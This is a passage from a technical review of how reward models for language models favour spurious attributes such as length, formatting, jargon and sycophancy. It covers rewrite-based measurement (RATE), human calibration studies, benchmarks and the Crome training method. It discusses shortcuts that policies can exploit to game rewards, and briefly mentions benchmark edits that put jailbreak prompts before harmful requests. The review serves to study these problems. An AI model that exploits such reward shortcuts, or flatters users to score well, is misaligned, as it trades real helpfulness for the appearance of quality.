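Bu and colleagues call the pairs in which labellers chose the longer answer "length-sensitive", and conclude that the two uniform methods overcorrect. But this split is based on the label rather than the prompt, so any model that stops rewarding length will make more errors on these pairs and fewer on the others, whatever the prompts called for. Overall accuracy also depends on the proportion of each group, and the standard model's error rates imply that labellers chose the longer answer in about 59% of the test pairs. If both groups had equal weight, accuracy would be 58.2% for the standard model, 59.2% with balanced data, 57.9% for ODIN and 61.5% for ALBM. Balancing the data would then no longer appear to reduce accuracy, and ALBM would still be the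 most accurate.

The policies trained on these rewards give better evidence. GPT-4o compared their answers with those of the policy trained on the standard reward model. On prompts where labellers had chosen the longer answer, the ODIN policy won 26% of comparisons and lost 40%. On the other prompts, it won 30% and lost 22%. A general bias toward longer answers in GPT-4o would not obviously produce this difference between prompts, so some prompts probably call for more detail.

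The policy trained with balanced data did worse, winning 20% of comparisons and losing 56% on prompts where labellers had preferred longer answers. Its answers averaged 125 tokens, compared with 198 before reinforcement learning and 261 for the standard policy. ALBM's policy averaged 228 tokens, and it won 37% of all comparisons and lost 28%.

ALBM beat both uniform methods in four further tests, two on other datasets and two with other base models. But in three of the four, it was 0.3 to 1.7 points less accurate than the standard reward model. The results suggest that adjusting for the prompt works better than suppressing length everywhere, but they don't show that it generally improves on the standard model.

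### What preference labels leave open

Preference data alone can't show which attributes are spurious, because no number of preference pairs can distinguish attributes that always vary together. Lamparth and colleagues note that separating them requires additional evidence or assumptions, such as edits that change one attribute at a time, trusted labels of true quality, or an assumption about what stays constant across datasets.

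Their definition of a spurious attribute also depends on which other attributes are under consideration. Attribute $\phi_i$ is spurious if, for someone who knows the prompt and all the other listed attributes, learning $\phi_i$ would not change the expected true quality:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R \mid x, \phi_1, \ldots, \phi_K\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[R \mid x, (\phi_j)_{j \neq i}\right]$$

Length may be spurious if the list of attributes includes the number of correct facts, but it counts as relevant if nobody has measured the facts, because it then carries information about them.

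Even a developer who knew exactly what caused each label would have to make a value judgment about which attributes should count. For example, labellers may prefer bold text for its own sake, and the developer would have to decide whether an assistant should cater to that. Fein and colleagues state their choice explicitly. They require that length not change the reward when correctness is held fixed, but they don't require the reward model to be neutral about length in every case.

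### Lists, rubrics and human judgements

The easiest way to decide which attributes should count is to use a fixed list. Shinoda and colleagues use five attributes that a program can measure: the number of characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers, and the share of an answer's words that also appear in the prompt. These measurements are exact and repeatable. But a fixed list ignores context, so numbered steps count the same in a recipe as in a letter of condolence, and it misses any shortcut that nobody anticipated.

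A rubric written for each prompt can distinguish these cases. A language model reads the prompt and lists what a good answer needs, which is how Crome identifies causal attributes. If the prompt asks for a thousand words, the rubric can include length. However, rubrics inherit the mistakes of the model that writes them, and a judge can still misapply a good rubric. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) classified the failures of rubric-based judging on one benchmark and had to include a category for errors with a cause outside the rubric.

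Human judgements come closest to what most developers want to know. Developers can show people pairs of answers that differ mainly in one attribute and count how often they prefer the one with more of it. The preference may depend on the question, since people may like lists for most questions but dislike them for some. But judgements are slow to collect and noisy, and people can also mistake polish for quality.

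It seems sensible to combine the three, using a list to identify suspected shortcuts, rubrics to handle differences between prompts, and a modest number of human judgements to check the list and the rubrics.

### From correlations to rewrites

Once the choice is made, the simplest measurement is the correlation between reward and length over a large collection of answers. It can mislead badly. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't fix the general level of scores for a prompt, so differences between prompts can create a correlation that has no bearing on which answer wins. Take two prompts with two answers each:

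| | Words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, shorter answer | 20 | 1.0 |
| Prompt A, longer answer | 40 | 0.8 |
| Prompt B, shorter answer | 200 | 3.0 |
| Prompt B, longer answer | 220 | 2.8 |

Across all four answers, the correlation between score and length is 0.98. But within each prompt the shorter answer scores higher, so best-of-N would always return it. This is why Fein and colleagues warn that a correction tuned to statistics pooled over prompts may not carry over to best-of-N.

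Computing the correlation separately for each prompt, over many sampled answers, removes this problem but still can't separate the effect of length from that of quality. If longer answers to a prompt tend to be more accurate, a reward model that scores only accuracy will show a positive correlation with length.

Separating the two requires editing the answers. The evaluator makes a counterfactual rewrite that changes one attribute and records how the scores change. The change in the margin measures how much the attribute affects the reward, which matters in reinforcement learning. The flip rate measures how often the edit changes which answer scores higher, which matters for best-of-N. The two measures can differ. For example, an edit that lowers the margin by 0.3 flips a pair that started at 0.1 but not one that started at 0.4. DynaCF, a training method covered later, uses a sensitivity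 score based on this kind of comparison.

Fein and colleagues measured length bias on school mathematics problems by having a language model expand correct answers from an average of 171 words to 477. They compared the original and expanded versions with the same wrong answers. A reward model that ignores length should pick the correct answer equally often in both cases. Bu and colleagues edited both answers in each pair. They measured accuracy with the preferred answer lengthened and the other shortened, then with the edits reversed, and called the difference the "length effect."

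### Why a single rewrite misleads

Unintended changes distort measurements as well as training data. A language model asked to lengthen an untidy answer will usually also fix its spelling and layout, so part of any rise in the score may come from these fixes rather than the added length.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) corrects for the other changes a rewriter makes, such as fixing spelling, by rewriting twice. To measure the effect of length on a short answer, the method uses a language model to lengthen the answer and then shorten the longer version. It compares these two rewrites and leaves out the original, because both rewrites have had their spelling fixed.

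In symbols, suppose the reward is $a(W) + b(\xi)$, where $W$ is 1 if the answer has the target attribute and 0 if not, and $\xi$ stands for everything the rewriter may change by accident. Let $\xi_0$ be the original's incidental features, and $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ those of the first and second rewrites. For an answer that starts without the attribute, the two estimates are

$$\text{one rewrite:}\quad a(1) - a(0) + b(\xi_1) - b(\xi_0)$$

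$$\text{two rewrites:}\quad a(1) - a(0) + b(\xi_1) - b(\xi_2)$$

If $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ come from the same distribution, the last two terms in the second line cancel on average. The last two terms in the first line usually don't, because originals are less tidy than rewrites.

One published example shows how much the estimates from one and two rewrites can differ. A short, mostly lower-case post about first-person shooters scored 0.117 under the ArmoRM reward model. A longer rewrite scored 0.155, and shortening that rewrite brought the score to 0.147. Comparing the original with the longer rewrite gives a length effect of 0.038, while comparing the two rewrites gives 0.007. Across the eight length examples that Reber and colleagues print for this dataset, the average effect is 0.019 with one rewrite and 0.002 with two. Eight texts are far too few for a firm estimate, but they show how the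 problem arises.

They also tested the method on an attribute whose true effect should be about zero. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then estimated how much the opening vowel changed the scores from FsfairX, the Llama 3 reward model. One misspelt review scored −7.6. Rewriting it to begin with a consonant also removed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Rewriting it back to begin with a vowel left the score at −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate, which compares the misspelt review with the first rewrite, suggests that the vowel lowered the score by 2 points. The double-rewrite estimate, which compares the two rewrites, suggests that it had no effect. As they added more typos, the single-rewrite estimate and the plain comparison of group averages both moved away from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

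For real reward models, the plain comparison gave much larger effects of length than RATE did. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons, which goes further than the evidence allows. RATE assumes that the rewriter's accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and that their effect on the reward simply adds to that of the target attribute. The first assumption is doubtful for length, since a model tends to add examples when it lengthens an answer and drop them when it shortens one. RATE therefore measures the effect of length together with whatever else this rewriter adds or removes. A small average effect can also matter a great deal once a policy optimises against the reward model, and Reber and colleagues acknowledge that the link from their estimates to a trained policy's behaviour is unclear.

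The method is cheap enough for routine use. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice with GPT-4o cost about $60.

### Comparing reward models with people

RATE measures how much a reward model responds to an attribute, but not how much it should. To address this gap, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) added human judgements in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They studied five attributes: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, meaning many broad claims in place of a few specific ones. For each attribute, they took 100 prompts and used double rewriting to make two versions of an answer, one with more of the attribute. Three people judged each pair by majority vote.

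They report two numbers for each attribute. Skew is how often the reward model gives the higher score to the version with more of the attribute. The target for skew is the rate at which people prefer that version, not 50%. Miscalibration is how often the reward model and the human majority disagree on individual pairs. A model can match the human rate and still disagree with the majority often, because it may favor the attribute on different prompts than people do.

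The four reward models tested, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, had all been trained on the same preference dataset, Skywork. On average they preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people did so 33.7% of the time. Miscalibration exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness. The reward models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, but people chose it about as often, and miscalibration was only about 15%. A fixed set of spurious attributes would therefore have been wrong to include list formatting. Three language models used as judges chose the sycophantic version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, against about 50% for people.

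These raters disliked longer answers, whereas those of Hu and colleagues liked them, probably because the two studies produced longer answers in different ways. Bharadwaj and colleagues told the rewriter to lengthen an answer and change nothing else, which produces padding. Hu and colleagues asked for comprehensive answers, which contain more information.

However, the human labels are noisy. The agreement score counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, so it can't fall below 67%. Three people choosing at random would score 71% to 75% if up to a third of their votes were ties. Agreement was 85.7% for vagueness but only 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy. People leaned towards the shorter version, preferring the longer one in 30 of the 89 usable pairs (33.7%), but the verdict on any single length pair is unreliable. Miscalibration on length would therefore be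 high even for a good reward model.

The training data may explain part of the skew. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, when only one answer had a list, labellers had chosen it 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for jargon. On the rewritten pairs, these attributes correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

### A fix that penalises the attribute

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to reduce the skew with more training data. They looked for preference pairs in which neither answer showed the attribute, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original chosen answer as the better one. They fine-tuned each reward model on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per attribute, and for the structure and jargon attributes they also mixed in some ordinary conversations. The table gives the change in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

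| Attribute | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

Average miscalibration across the five attributes fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. The evidence of improvement is clear for jargon and vagueness. For length, the reward models chose the longer version less often, but the data are insufficient to show that they agreed with people more.

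In another run, they trained on length, jargon and vagueness together, with 500 pairs for each. Length skew fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, a little over halfway to the human figure of 33.7%. Jargon skew fell from 47.5% to about 23%, close to the human 20.9%, and vagueness skew fell from about 61% to 38.5%. The RewardBench score dropped by about 0.9%.

Structure and sycophancy got slightly worse, although the intervals are consistent with no change. This is unsurprising, because the answer with more of the attribute is the worse one in every added pair. Unlike ties, such pairs can push the attribute's weight below zero. The reward models already matched people on structure and were less inclined than people towards sycophancy, so lowering these weights further could only widen the gap. A trainer who measures human skew first can leave such attributes alone.

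### How the benchmarks test reward models

Running rewrites and human studies for every new model is a lot of work, so developers often rely on public benchmarks. RewardBench gives a reward model a prompt with two answers, one labelled better. The score is the share of pairs the model ranks correctly, and guessing gives 50%. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) note in *RM-Bench* that such benchmarks often take the better answer from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak one. A reward model can then score well by recognising the strong model's style.

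*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test, with 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus and ties. About 70% are real user prompts that had not appeared in earlier tests. Outside the ties domain, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model must score the right one highest, so random guessing gives 25%. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores.

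Models score about 20 points lower than on RewardBench, but some of that drop comes from the format, which requires a model to score the correct answer above three wrong ones instead of one. If a model scores the correct answer above any single wrong answer 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it scores it above all three only 73% of the time.

The ties domain of RewardBench 2 tests both sensitivity and invariance. For a prompt such as "Name a color of the rainbow", every correct answer should outscore every incorrect one, and the gap between correct and incorrect answers should be larger than the spread among the correct ones. Scores of 3.0 for red, 2.2 for green and 2.0 for brown meet the first condition but not the second, because red leads green by more than green leads brown. The second condition tests invariance to which correct answer the policy gives, not to style. None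 of the benchmark's six domains deliberately varies length or formatting, so a high score is little evidence that a reward model avoids those shortcuts.

RM-Bench does vary them. GPT-4o wrote both the right and the wrong answers for most prompts, which removes the clue of a stronger author. For chat prompts, the builders induced it to insert factual errors and had people check the result. For code and mathematics, they sampled several answers and used unit tests or known solutions to find a right and a wrong one. GPT-4o then stripped the formatting from each answer to make a plain version, and summarised that to make a short one. Three versions of each answer give nine comparisons per prompt:

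| | Wrong answer short | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer detailed and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answer short** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Right answer detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Right answer detailed and formatted** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

A reward model that relied only on style would score 100% on Easy and 0% on Hard. One unaffected by style would score about the same on all three splits, and its Normal accuracy would show how well it detects errors. Averaging the three scores hides this difference. When Shinoda and colleagues applied an existing length correction to FsfairX, Easy accuracy fell from 88% to 60% and Hard accuracy rose from 50% to 80%. The overall score stayed at 71%, even though the correction had replaced a preference for rich style with a preference for plain style.

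An example from RM-Bench shows both poor sensitivity and poor invariance in a reward model. A one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat scored 4.48 when it correctly named quantum superposition and 4.47 when it wrongly named entanglement. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raised its score to 4.66, an increase 19 times as large as the difference between the correct and wrong versions.

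However, the style versions differ in how informative they are, most of all in the chat domain. Correct chat answers average 40 tokens in the short version and 351 in the detailed one, so some preference for the detailed version is reasonable. The gap is smaller in mathematics, where the averages are 319 and 500 tokens. Hard accuracy on chat prompts therefore reflects both style bias and a legitimate preference for detail.

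*reWordBench* (2025) tests invariance more directly by rewording RewardBench items in ways that should not affect which answer is better, such as paraphrasing. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* describes three families of these edits, one of them aimed at code, mathematics and safety prompts. All the leading RewardBench models that *reWordBench* tested lost accuracy after the edits, which indicates brittleness. Steady accuracy would be weaker evidence of invariance, because edits that correct wrong rankings can offset edits that reverse right ones. Language models wrote some of the paraphrases, with only small manual checks that the meaning was preserved.

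All these benchmarks score fixed sets of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such score can certify that a fix worked, a result discussed later with optimised policies.

### Length-controlled win rates

AlpacaEval tests the policy instead of the reward model. A language model judges whether the policy's answer or a baseline model's answer to each prompt is better, and the win rate is the share that the policy wins. Since the judge may favour length, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a statistical adjustment. As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, it fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the prompt, the model and the difference in length. It then sets the length difference to zero and averages the predictions. In simplified form,

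$$P(\text{policy wins}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(m + p + \ell)}}$$

where $m$, $p$ and $\ell$ are the contributions of the model, the prompt and the length difference. If $m + p$ is 0.2 and $\ell$ is 0.6, the predicted win rate is 69%, and setting $\ell$ to zero reduces it to 55%. The adjustment raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on votes by human users, from 0.93 to 0.98.

The regression needs some answers close in length to the baseline's. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that if a policy always writes longer answers than the baseline, the data contain no evidence about how it would do at equal length. The adjusted figure is then an extrapolation, and AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. In one of the paper's experiments, training lengthened answers by 1,883 characters on average.

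Hu and colleagues object more broadly that length-controlled win rates don't match human preferences. For GPT-4's concise answers, the length-controlled rate was 35.2%, but people preferred them only 10.8% of the time. However, people compared the answers at their natural lengths, while the length-controlled rate estimates how often the answers would win at equal lengths. Hu and colleagues' alternative benchmark, AdapAlpaca, allows a fairer comparison because it matches each answer with a baseline answer of similar length. In their human evaluation on that benchmark, people preferred the concise answers 29.6% of the time, much closer to the length-controlled rate.

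The same comparison is possible for three models. For their longer answers, the average gap between the adjusted rate and the human rate falls from 9.4 points to 4.6 when the lengths match. For the concise answers of Llama 3 70B and Qwen1.5 72B, the gap stays at about 20 points. Answers written to be brief will nearly always be shorter than the baseline's, and the regression has the least data there.

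## The Crome procedure for training both aims together

Crome adds sensitivity pairs and tie pairs to an ordinary preference dataset and trains one reward model on the combined data. Researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities released a first version of the paper in June 2025 and presented the final version, *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, at the ICLR 2026 machine learning conference. For each prompt, a large language model (the oracle) names the attributes that should count, and the tie pairs are meant to cover all other attributes, so the method needs no list of spurious ones.

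### What Crome assumes about answers

The developers assume that the true reward $R^*$ depends only on the prompt $Q$ and the answer's causal attributes $C$. Someone who knew both would learn nothing more about quality from the spurious attributes $S$:

$$R^* \perp S \mid Q, C$$

The developers also assume that using different labellers or a different source of answers could change the correlations between spurious attributes and quality, but not the link from causal attributes to reward.

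In Crome's causal model, an answer has far more spurious attributes than causal ones, and changing either kind can change the other. The oracle therefore changes causal attributes, one at a time, instead of trying to edit spurious ones directly. It needs only a short list of causal attributes for each prompt.

### From one prompt to ten rewrites

The oracle in the main experiments was Gemini 2.0 Flash. It reads a prompt with its preferred and rejected answers, names five attributes that matter for that prompt, and lists five concrete features that raise or lower each attribute. It then rewrites the preferred answer five times, making one attribute worse each time, and the rejected answer five times, making one attribute better. Each rewrite forms a sensitivity pair with its original.

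One prompt in the training data asks for a table showing two potential causes of global warming. The preferred answer has a table explaining how greenhouse gases and changes in land use warm the planet, followed by a note that there are other causes. The rejected answer has a similar table with less explanation and refers to a "Table 1" that does not exist. The oracle chose accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness as the causal attributes, and format counts here because the user asked for a table.

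| Attribute | Worse version of the preferred answer | Better version of the rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | States that greenhouse gases make the sky brighter | Explains that the gases trap heat and that dark surfaces absorb more sunlight |
| Completeness | Leaves the description column empty | Adds heat trapping, an example and a note about other causes |
| Clarity | Omits how each cause leads to warming | Adds heat trapping, an example and a short definition of albedo |
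| Format | Turns the table into running text | Adds an introductory sentence |
| Conciseness | Adds filler and repetition | Removes the table's header row |

The oracle then checks whether each rewrite changed the intended attribute and nothing else. Nine of the ten passed. The more concise version of the rejected answer failed, perhaps because it damaged the table.

Some rewrites that passed still changed more than one thing. The more accurate version of the rejected answer has 96 words, compared with 64 in the original, so a reward model could learn from this pair to reward length. The rewrites that improve completeness and clarity add much the same material, which makes it hard to learn the two attributes separately. The preferred answer also wrongly claims that cleared land reflects less sunlight than forest, when it usually reflects more. The version with worse clarity leaves this claim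 out but is still labeled as the worse answer.

Conciseness pairs directly counter a length shortcut, because the padded version is longer and is labeled worse. Conciseness appears in three of the ten example Gemini rubrics that the developers printed. Crome can therefore train a reward model to score padding lower even without ties.

Across the whole dataset, length differences cluster more tightly around zero in the sensitivity pairs than in the original pairs, with no general shift towards longer winners, so the increase in the warming example may be larger than usual. The developers also compared the rubrics that two oracles, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, produced for 50 prompts. About 3.6 of the five attributes matched, but many attributes are as broad as "accuracy" or "clarity", so the agreement is only weak evidence that the rubrics are right.

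### Ties from unrelated questions

Crome makes a tie pair by taking two answers to the same prompt and attaching them to an unrelated question. One example in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* uses two answers about the themes of *The Chances*, an English Renaissance comedy. The new question is how RS232 and RS485, two standards for sending data between devices, differ. Neither answer helps with that question, so Crome treats them as equally good, although they differ in length and wording.

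This avoids having to rewrite an answer's style without changing its content, which is difficult. Crome makes ties from sensitivity pairs as well as original pairs. If an accuracy rewrite also made an answer longer, the resulting tie has the same difference in length, but neither answer deserves a higher score.

### Filtering the pairs

With ten sensitivity pairs and ten ties for each original pair, the dataset would be 21 times its original size. Checking and filtering reduce this to about 3.5 times. The filter uses a baseline reward model trained only on the original pairs, and keeps a new pair if the baseline's predicted probability differs from the pair's target by more than 0.2.

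For a sensitivity pair, the target is a 100% chance that the better answer wins. The pair is kept if the baseline gives that answer less than an 80% chance, a margin below 1.39. For a tie, the target is 50%, and the tie is kept if the baseline gives either answer more than a 70% chance, a margin of at least 0.85 in one direction. Dropping the other ties has little effect on training, because a tie produces no gradient when the model already scores both answers equally.

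The filter can increase the share of wrong labels, because the baseline is also likely to disagree with the label when a rewrite has failed and the label is wrong. Suppose 5% of the new pairs have wrong labels, and the filter keeps 60% of those but only 10% of the correctly labelled pairs. One pair in eight then survives, which is about the proportion Crome keeps, and 24% of the survivors have wrong labels. These percentages are invented, but they show why the oracle's checks matter more than the error rate before filtering suggests.

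### The combined loss

Crome uses the Bradley-Terry loss for the original pairs and the sensitivity pairs, and adds a second term for ties. With $m$ for the margin and $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{\text{original, sensitivity}} \log \sigma(m) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_{\text{ties}} \left[\log \sigma(m) + \log \sigma(-m)\right]$$

The tie term is smallest when the margin is zero and has the same effect as Moya and colleagues' random labels. Crome sets $\lambda = 1$, so a tie has the same weight as any other pair.

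The formula printed in the ICLR version has an extra minus sign in the tie term. As printed, the loss would fall as the margin on a tie grew, so training would push the scores of equally good answers apart. The surrounding text describes a term that encourages a zero margin, so the minus sign is almost certainly a misprint.

### A theorem about sensitivity pairs

The 2025 preprint of *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* includes a theorem on why rewriting causal attributes might be enough, even when an answer has many unknown spurious attributes. The theorem assumes $k$ causal and $\ell$ spurious attributes, each present or absent. The true reward is a weighted sum of causal attributes and products of two causal attributes. The learned reward can also use spurious attributes and products involving them.

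Each of the $m$ training pairs contains an answer and an ideal rewrite with one causal attribute flipped. The learner sees the exact difference in true reward. Among all the weights that fit these differences, it chooses those with the smallest sum of absolute values. With high probability, the error in the learned weights $\hat\theta$ then satisfies

$$\|\hat\theta - \theta\|_2 \le c\, \|\theta_{\text{rest}}\|_1 \left(\frac{4}{k} + \sqrt{\frac{8\log(k+\ell)}{m}}\right)$$

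where $\theta$ holds the true weights, $\theta_{\text{rest}}$ leaves out the largest of them, and $c$ is a constant. The number of spurious attributes appears only inside a logarithm. With five causal attributes, going from 100 spurious attributes to 10,000 increases the second term in the brackets by only about 41%.

The result assumes that changing a causal attribute never changes a spurious one. The two answers in each pair then have identical spurious attributes, so the data contain no direct evidence about the weight on length. The learner sets that weight to zero because it favors small weights. Crome's reward model also trains on the original pairs, which can still favor longer answers, and real rewrites often change length. The theorem covers neither complication, and it doesn't include ties.

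The bound is also too loose for a rubric of five attributes. In the proof, fewer than $k/80$ weights count as "the largest", so with $k=5$ there are none, and $\theta_{\text{rest}}$ contains every weight. The constant in the proof is $4\sqrt{2}$, which makes the bound at least 4.5 times the sum of the absolute weights, even though setting every weight to zero would give an error no larger than that sum. The ICLR version omits the theorem and lists formal guarantees of invariance as future work.

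### Accuracy on RewardBench

The developers trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 60,000 preference pairs, and used Gemma 2 9B as their main base model. They built Bradley-Terry reward models, which score each answer separately, and pairwise models, which read both answers together and predict which is better. They compared Crome with a model trained only on the original pairs and with RRM, an earlier method that adds pairs combining answers to different prompts. The table gives RewardBench accuracy, averaged over three training runs.

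| Form | Method | Average | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | Plain | 81.22% | 97.90% | 63.64% | 77.48% | 85.88% |
| Pairwise | RRM | 82.54% | 97.12% | 71.05% | 74.70% | 87.27% |
| Pairwise | Crome | 87.84% | 97.54% | 72.30% | 87.14% | 94.39% |
| Bradley-Terry | Plain | 79.14% | 97.26% | 58.85% | 69.30% | 91.17% |
| Bradley-Terry | RRM | 83.46% | 97.21% | 69.15% | 73.13% | 94.35% |
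| Bradley-Terry | Crome | 85.46% | 96.28% | 65.83% | 84.05% | 95.70% |

Crome's best result comes from the pairwise form, where it leads RRM by 5.3 points. The lead falls to 2.0 points in the Bradley-Terry form, which, unlike the pairwise form, scores each answer individually. The remaining lead comes entirely from safety prompts. Across the other three categories, Crome averages 85.9% and RRM 86.9%. On Chat-Hard, a set of difficult chat comparisons, Crome is 3.3 points behind RRM but 7.0 points ahead of the plain model.

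The developers repeated the comparison with two other base models, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 2B. Across both forms of all three base models, Crome had higher average and safety scores than RRM in all six comparisons. It scored lower than RRM on Chat-Hard in three and on ordinary chat in five.

Crome's advantage was smaller with better preference data. When the developers trained on 20,000 prompts from the Skywork dataset instead, the average was 85.4% for the plain model, 88.6% for RRM and 90.4% for Crome. Crome led RRM by 1.8 points, and safety contributed little to that lead.

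### Which added pairs produce the gains

The developers removed or replaced one part of the method at a time, and this ablation separates the effect of ties from that of sensitivity pairs. They trained one pairwise model with sensitivity pairs but no ties, and others with different kinds of tie. Paraphrase ties pair an answer with a reworded copy. For matched-content ties, the oracle rewrites the rejected answer in its original style but with the preferred answer's causal attributes. The table gives the difference from RRM in percentage points.

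| Pairs added to the original data | RewardBench average | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | reWordBench average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity pairs only | +3.5 | −7.0 | +13.5 | +7.0 | +9.2 |
| Plus ties on unrelated questions (standard Crome) | +5.4 | +0.7 | +13.2 | +7.2 | +8.1 |
| Plus paraphrase ties | +3.3 | −7.6 | +13.6 | +6.8 | +9.9 |
| Plus matched-content ties | +3.4 | −5.3 | +13.8 | +4.5 | +12.5 |
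| Plus unrelated-question and matched-content ties | +4.6 | −1.1 | +13.4 | +5.7 | +11.3 |

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* claims that every kind of tie beats sensitivity pairs alone, but in its own RewardBench charts, paraphrase ties (+3.3) and matched-content ties (+3.4) scored slightly below sensitivity pairs alone (+3.5). The category results average to the same figures, so a mislabelled bar in the chart of averages can't explain the discrepancy. The differences are small enough to be noise, but the results don't show that these two kinds of tie improve RewardBench accuracy over sensitivity pairs alone.

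Adding ties on unrelated questions to the sensitivity pairs raised the RewardBench average by 1.9 points, with nearly all of the gain coming from Chat-Hard. Sensitivity pairs alone had already produced the large gains on safety and reasoning. On reWordBench, which tests invariance more directly, standard Crome scored 1.1 points lower than sensitivity pairs alone, while the version with matched-content ties scored 3.3 points higher.

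Crome's accuracy also depends on the choice of attributes. In a separate test, the developers replaced the oracle's rubrics with a fixed list: emojis, length, formatting, fluency, and active or passive voice. RewardBench accuracy was 4.6 points lower than with standard Crome.

### Do ties on unrelated questions carry over?

A policy usually answers the question it receives, so ties on unrelated questions help only if their effect carries over to relevant answers. The earlier two-feature example, in which a unit of length added 26% as much reward as a unit of quality, shows when this could happen. If the trainer reuses each original pair once as a tie on an unrelated question, the result depends on which features still affect the score on that question.

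| Features that affect the score on an unrelated question | Quality weight | Length weight | Length relative to quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both quality and length | 0.452 | 0.119 | 26% |
| Length only | 0.957 | 0.109 | 11% |
| Neither | 0.905 | 0.238 | 26% |

If quality and length both still affect the scores of off-topic answers, the ties penalise them equally. Both weights halve and the bias stays the same. If neither affects those scores, perhaps because the model gives every off-topic answer the same low score, the tie loss is already at its minimum, so the ties have no effect on training. The ties reduce the shortcut only if length raises the score of any answer but quality raises it only for relevant ones.

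This is plausible for length, since a word count doesn't depend on the question but correctness does. A large neural network could still satisfy the ties by learning to reward length only in relevant answers, which would leave the shortcut intact for those answers. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* gives a similar example, in which a model that favours bullet points learns from ties to reward them only when the answer is relevant.

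The improvement on Chat-Hard fits either explanation. In many of its pairs, the wrong answer is a polished reply to a slightly different instruction. A model that had learned to ignore polish in off-topic answers would do better on these pairs even if it still overvalued polish elsewhere. Testing whether the ties carry over to relevant answers would require changing the length of those answers and comparing the scores from models trained with and without the ties.

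Matched-content ties don't have this problem because both answers address the original question. But the oracle often fails to match the content exactly, and the developers still recommend ties on unrelated questions. The reWordBench results suggest that matched-content ties are worth improving.

### When the correct answer is shorter

The developers also used the pairwise form to test length bias, on RewardBench pairs in which the correct answer was shorter by at least a set number of tokens.

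| Correct answer shorter by at least | Pairs | Plain | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 1,105 | 65.25% | 68.60% | 83.08% |
| 50 tokens | 970 | 64.38% | 67.99% | 83.20% |
| 100 tokens | 761 | 63.54% | 67.74% | 83.24% |

As the length gap grows, the plain model becomes slightly less accurate while Crome's accuracy stays the same. At a gap of 100 tokens, Crome leads RRM by 15.5 points on 761 pairs, far more than chance could explain. This is the clearest sign that Crome relies less on length.

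Some of that lead may come from safety prompts instead of reduced length bias. Refusals are usually short, so these pairs probably include many harmful requests where refusing is correct, and Crome's advantage is largest on safety. The test also leaves out pairs in which the correct answer is longer, so it can't show whether Crome became indifferent to length or began to prefer short answers. The developers also didn't run this test on the model without ties, so some of the improvement may come from conciseness pairs.

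### Results on reWordBench and RewardBench 2

The reWordBench data were not public, so the developers rebuilt the benchmark from its description and tested 23 kinds of edit. Across three runs of the pairwise form, average accuracy was 60.0% for the plain model, 64.7% for RRM and 72.7% for Crome. In one comparison that reported each kind of edit separately, Crome beat RRM on 21 of the 23, with an average gain of 9.1 points and a median of 5.6.

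The largest gains, of 28 to 51 points, were on three edits that place a jailbreak prompt, written to get around safety training, before a harmful request. Another edit, one of the closest to a style shortcut, swaps the usual answer formats in arithmetic problems, for example between LaTeX and Markdown. Crome beat RRM on this edit by 24.5 points. The gain was at least 13 points in every combination of base model and form, which is good evidence that Crome relies less on that kind of formatting.

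Crome did 31.1 points worse than RRM on an edit that appends the wrong answer's code to the correct answer's and vice versa. The appended code never runs because it comes after the function returns. With Qwen2.5 7B as the base model, however, Crome did 19.8 points better than RRM on the same edit. In the Bradley-Terry form of Gemma 2 9B, the two were about level on that edit, but Crome did 18.9 points worse on one of the edits that add comments such as "# bad" to code.

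Crome scores higher than the plain model and RRM on both the original and the edited prompts, so its lead on the edited ones doesn't by itself show greater invariance. The developers therefore calculated how much of its accuracy each model lost to the edits. In the pairwise form, Crome was only slightly more robust by this measure, losing 19.8%, compared with 21.5% for RRM and 21.8% for the plain model.

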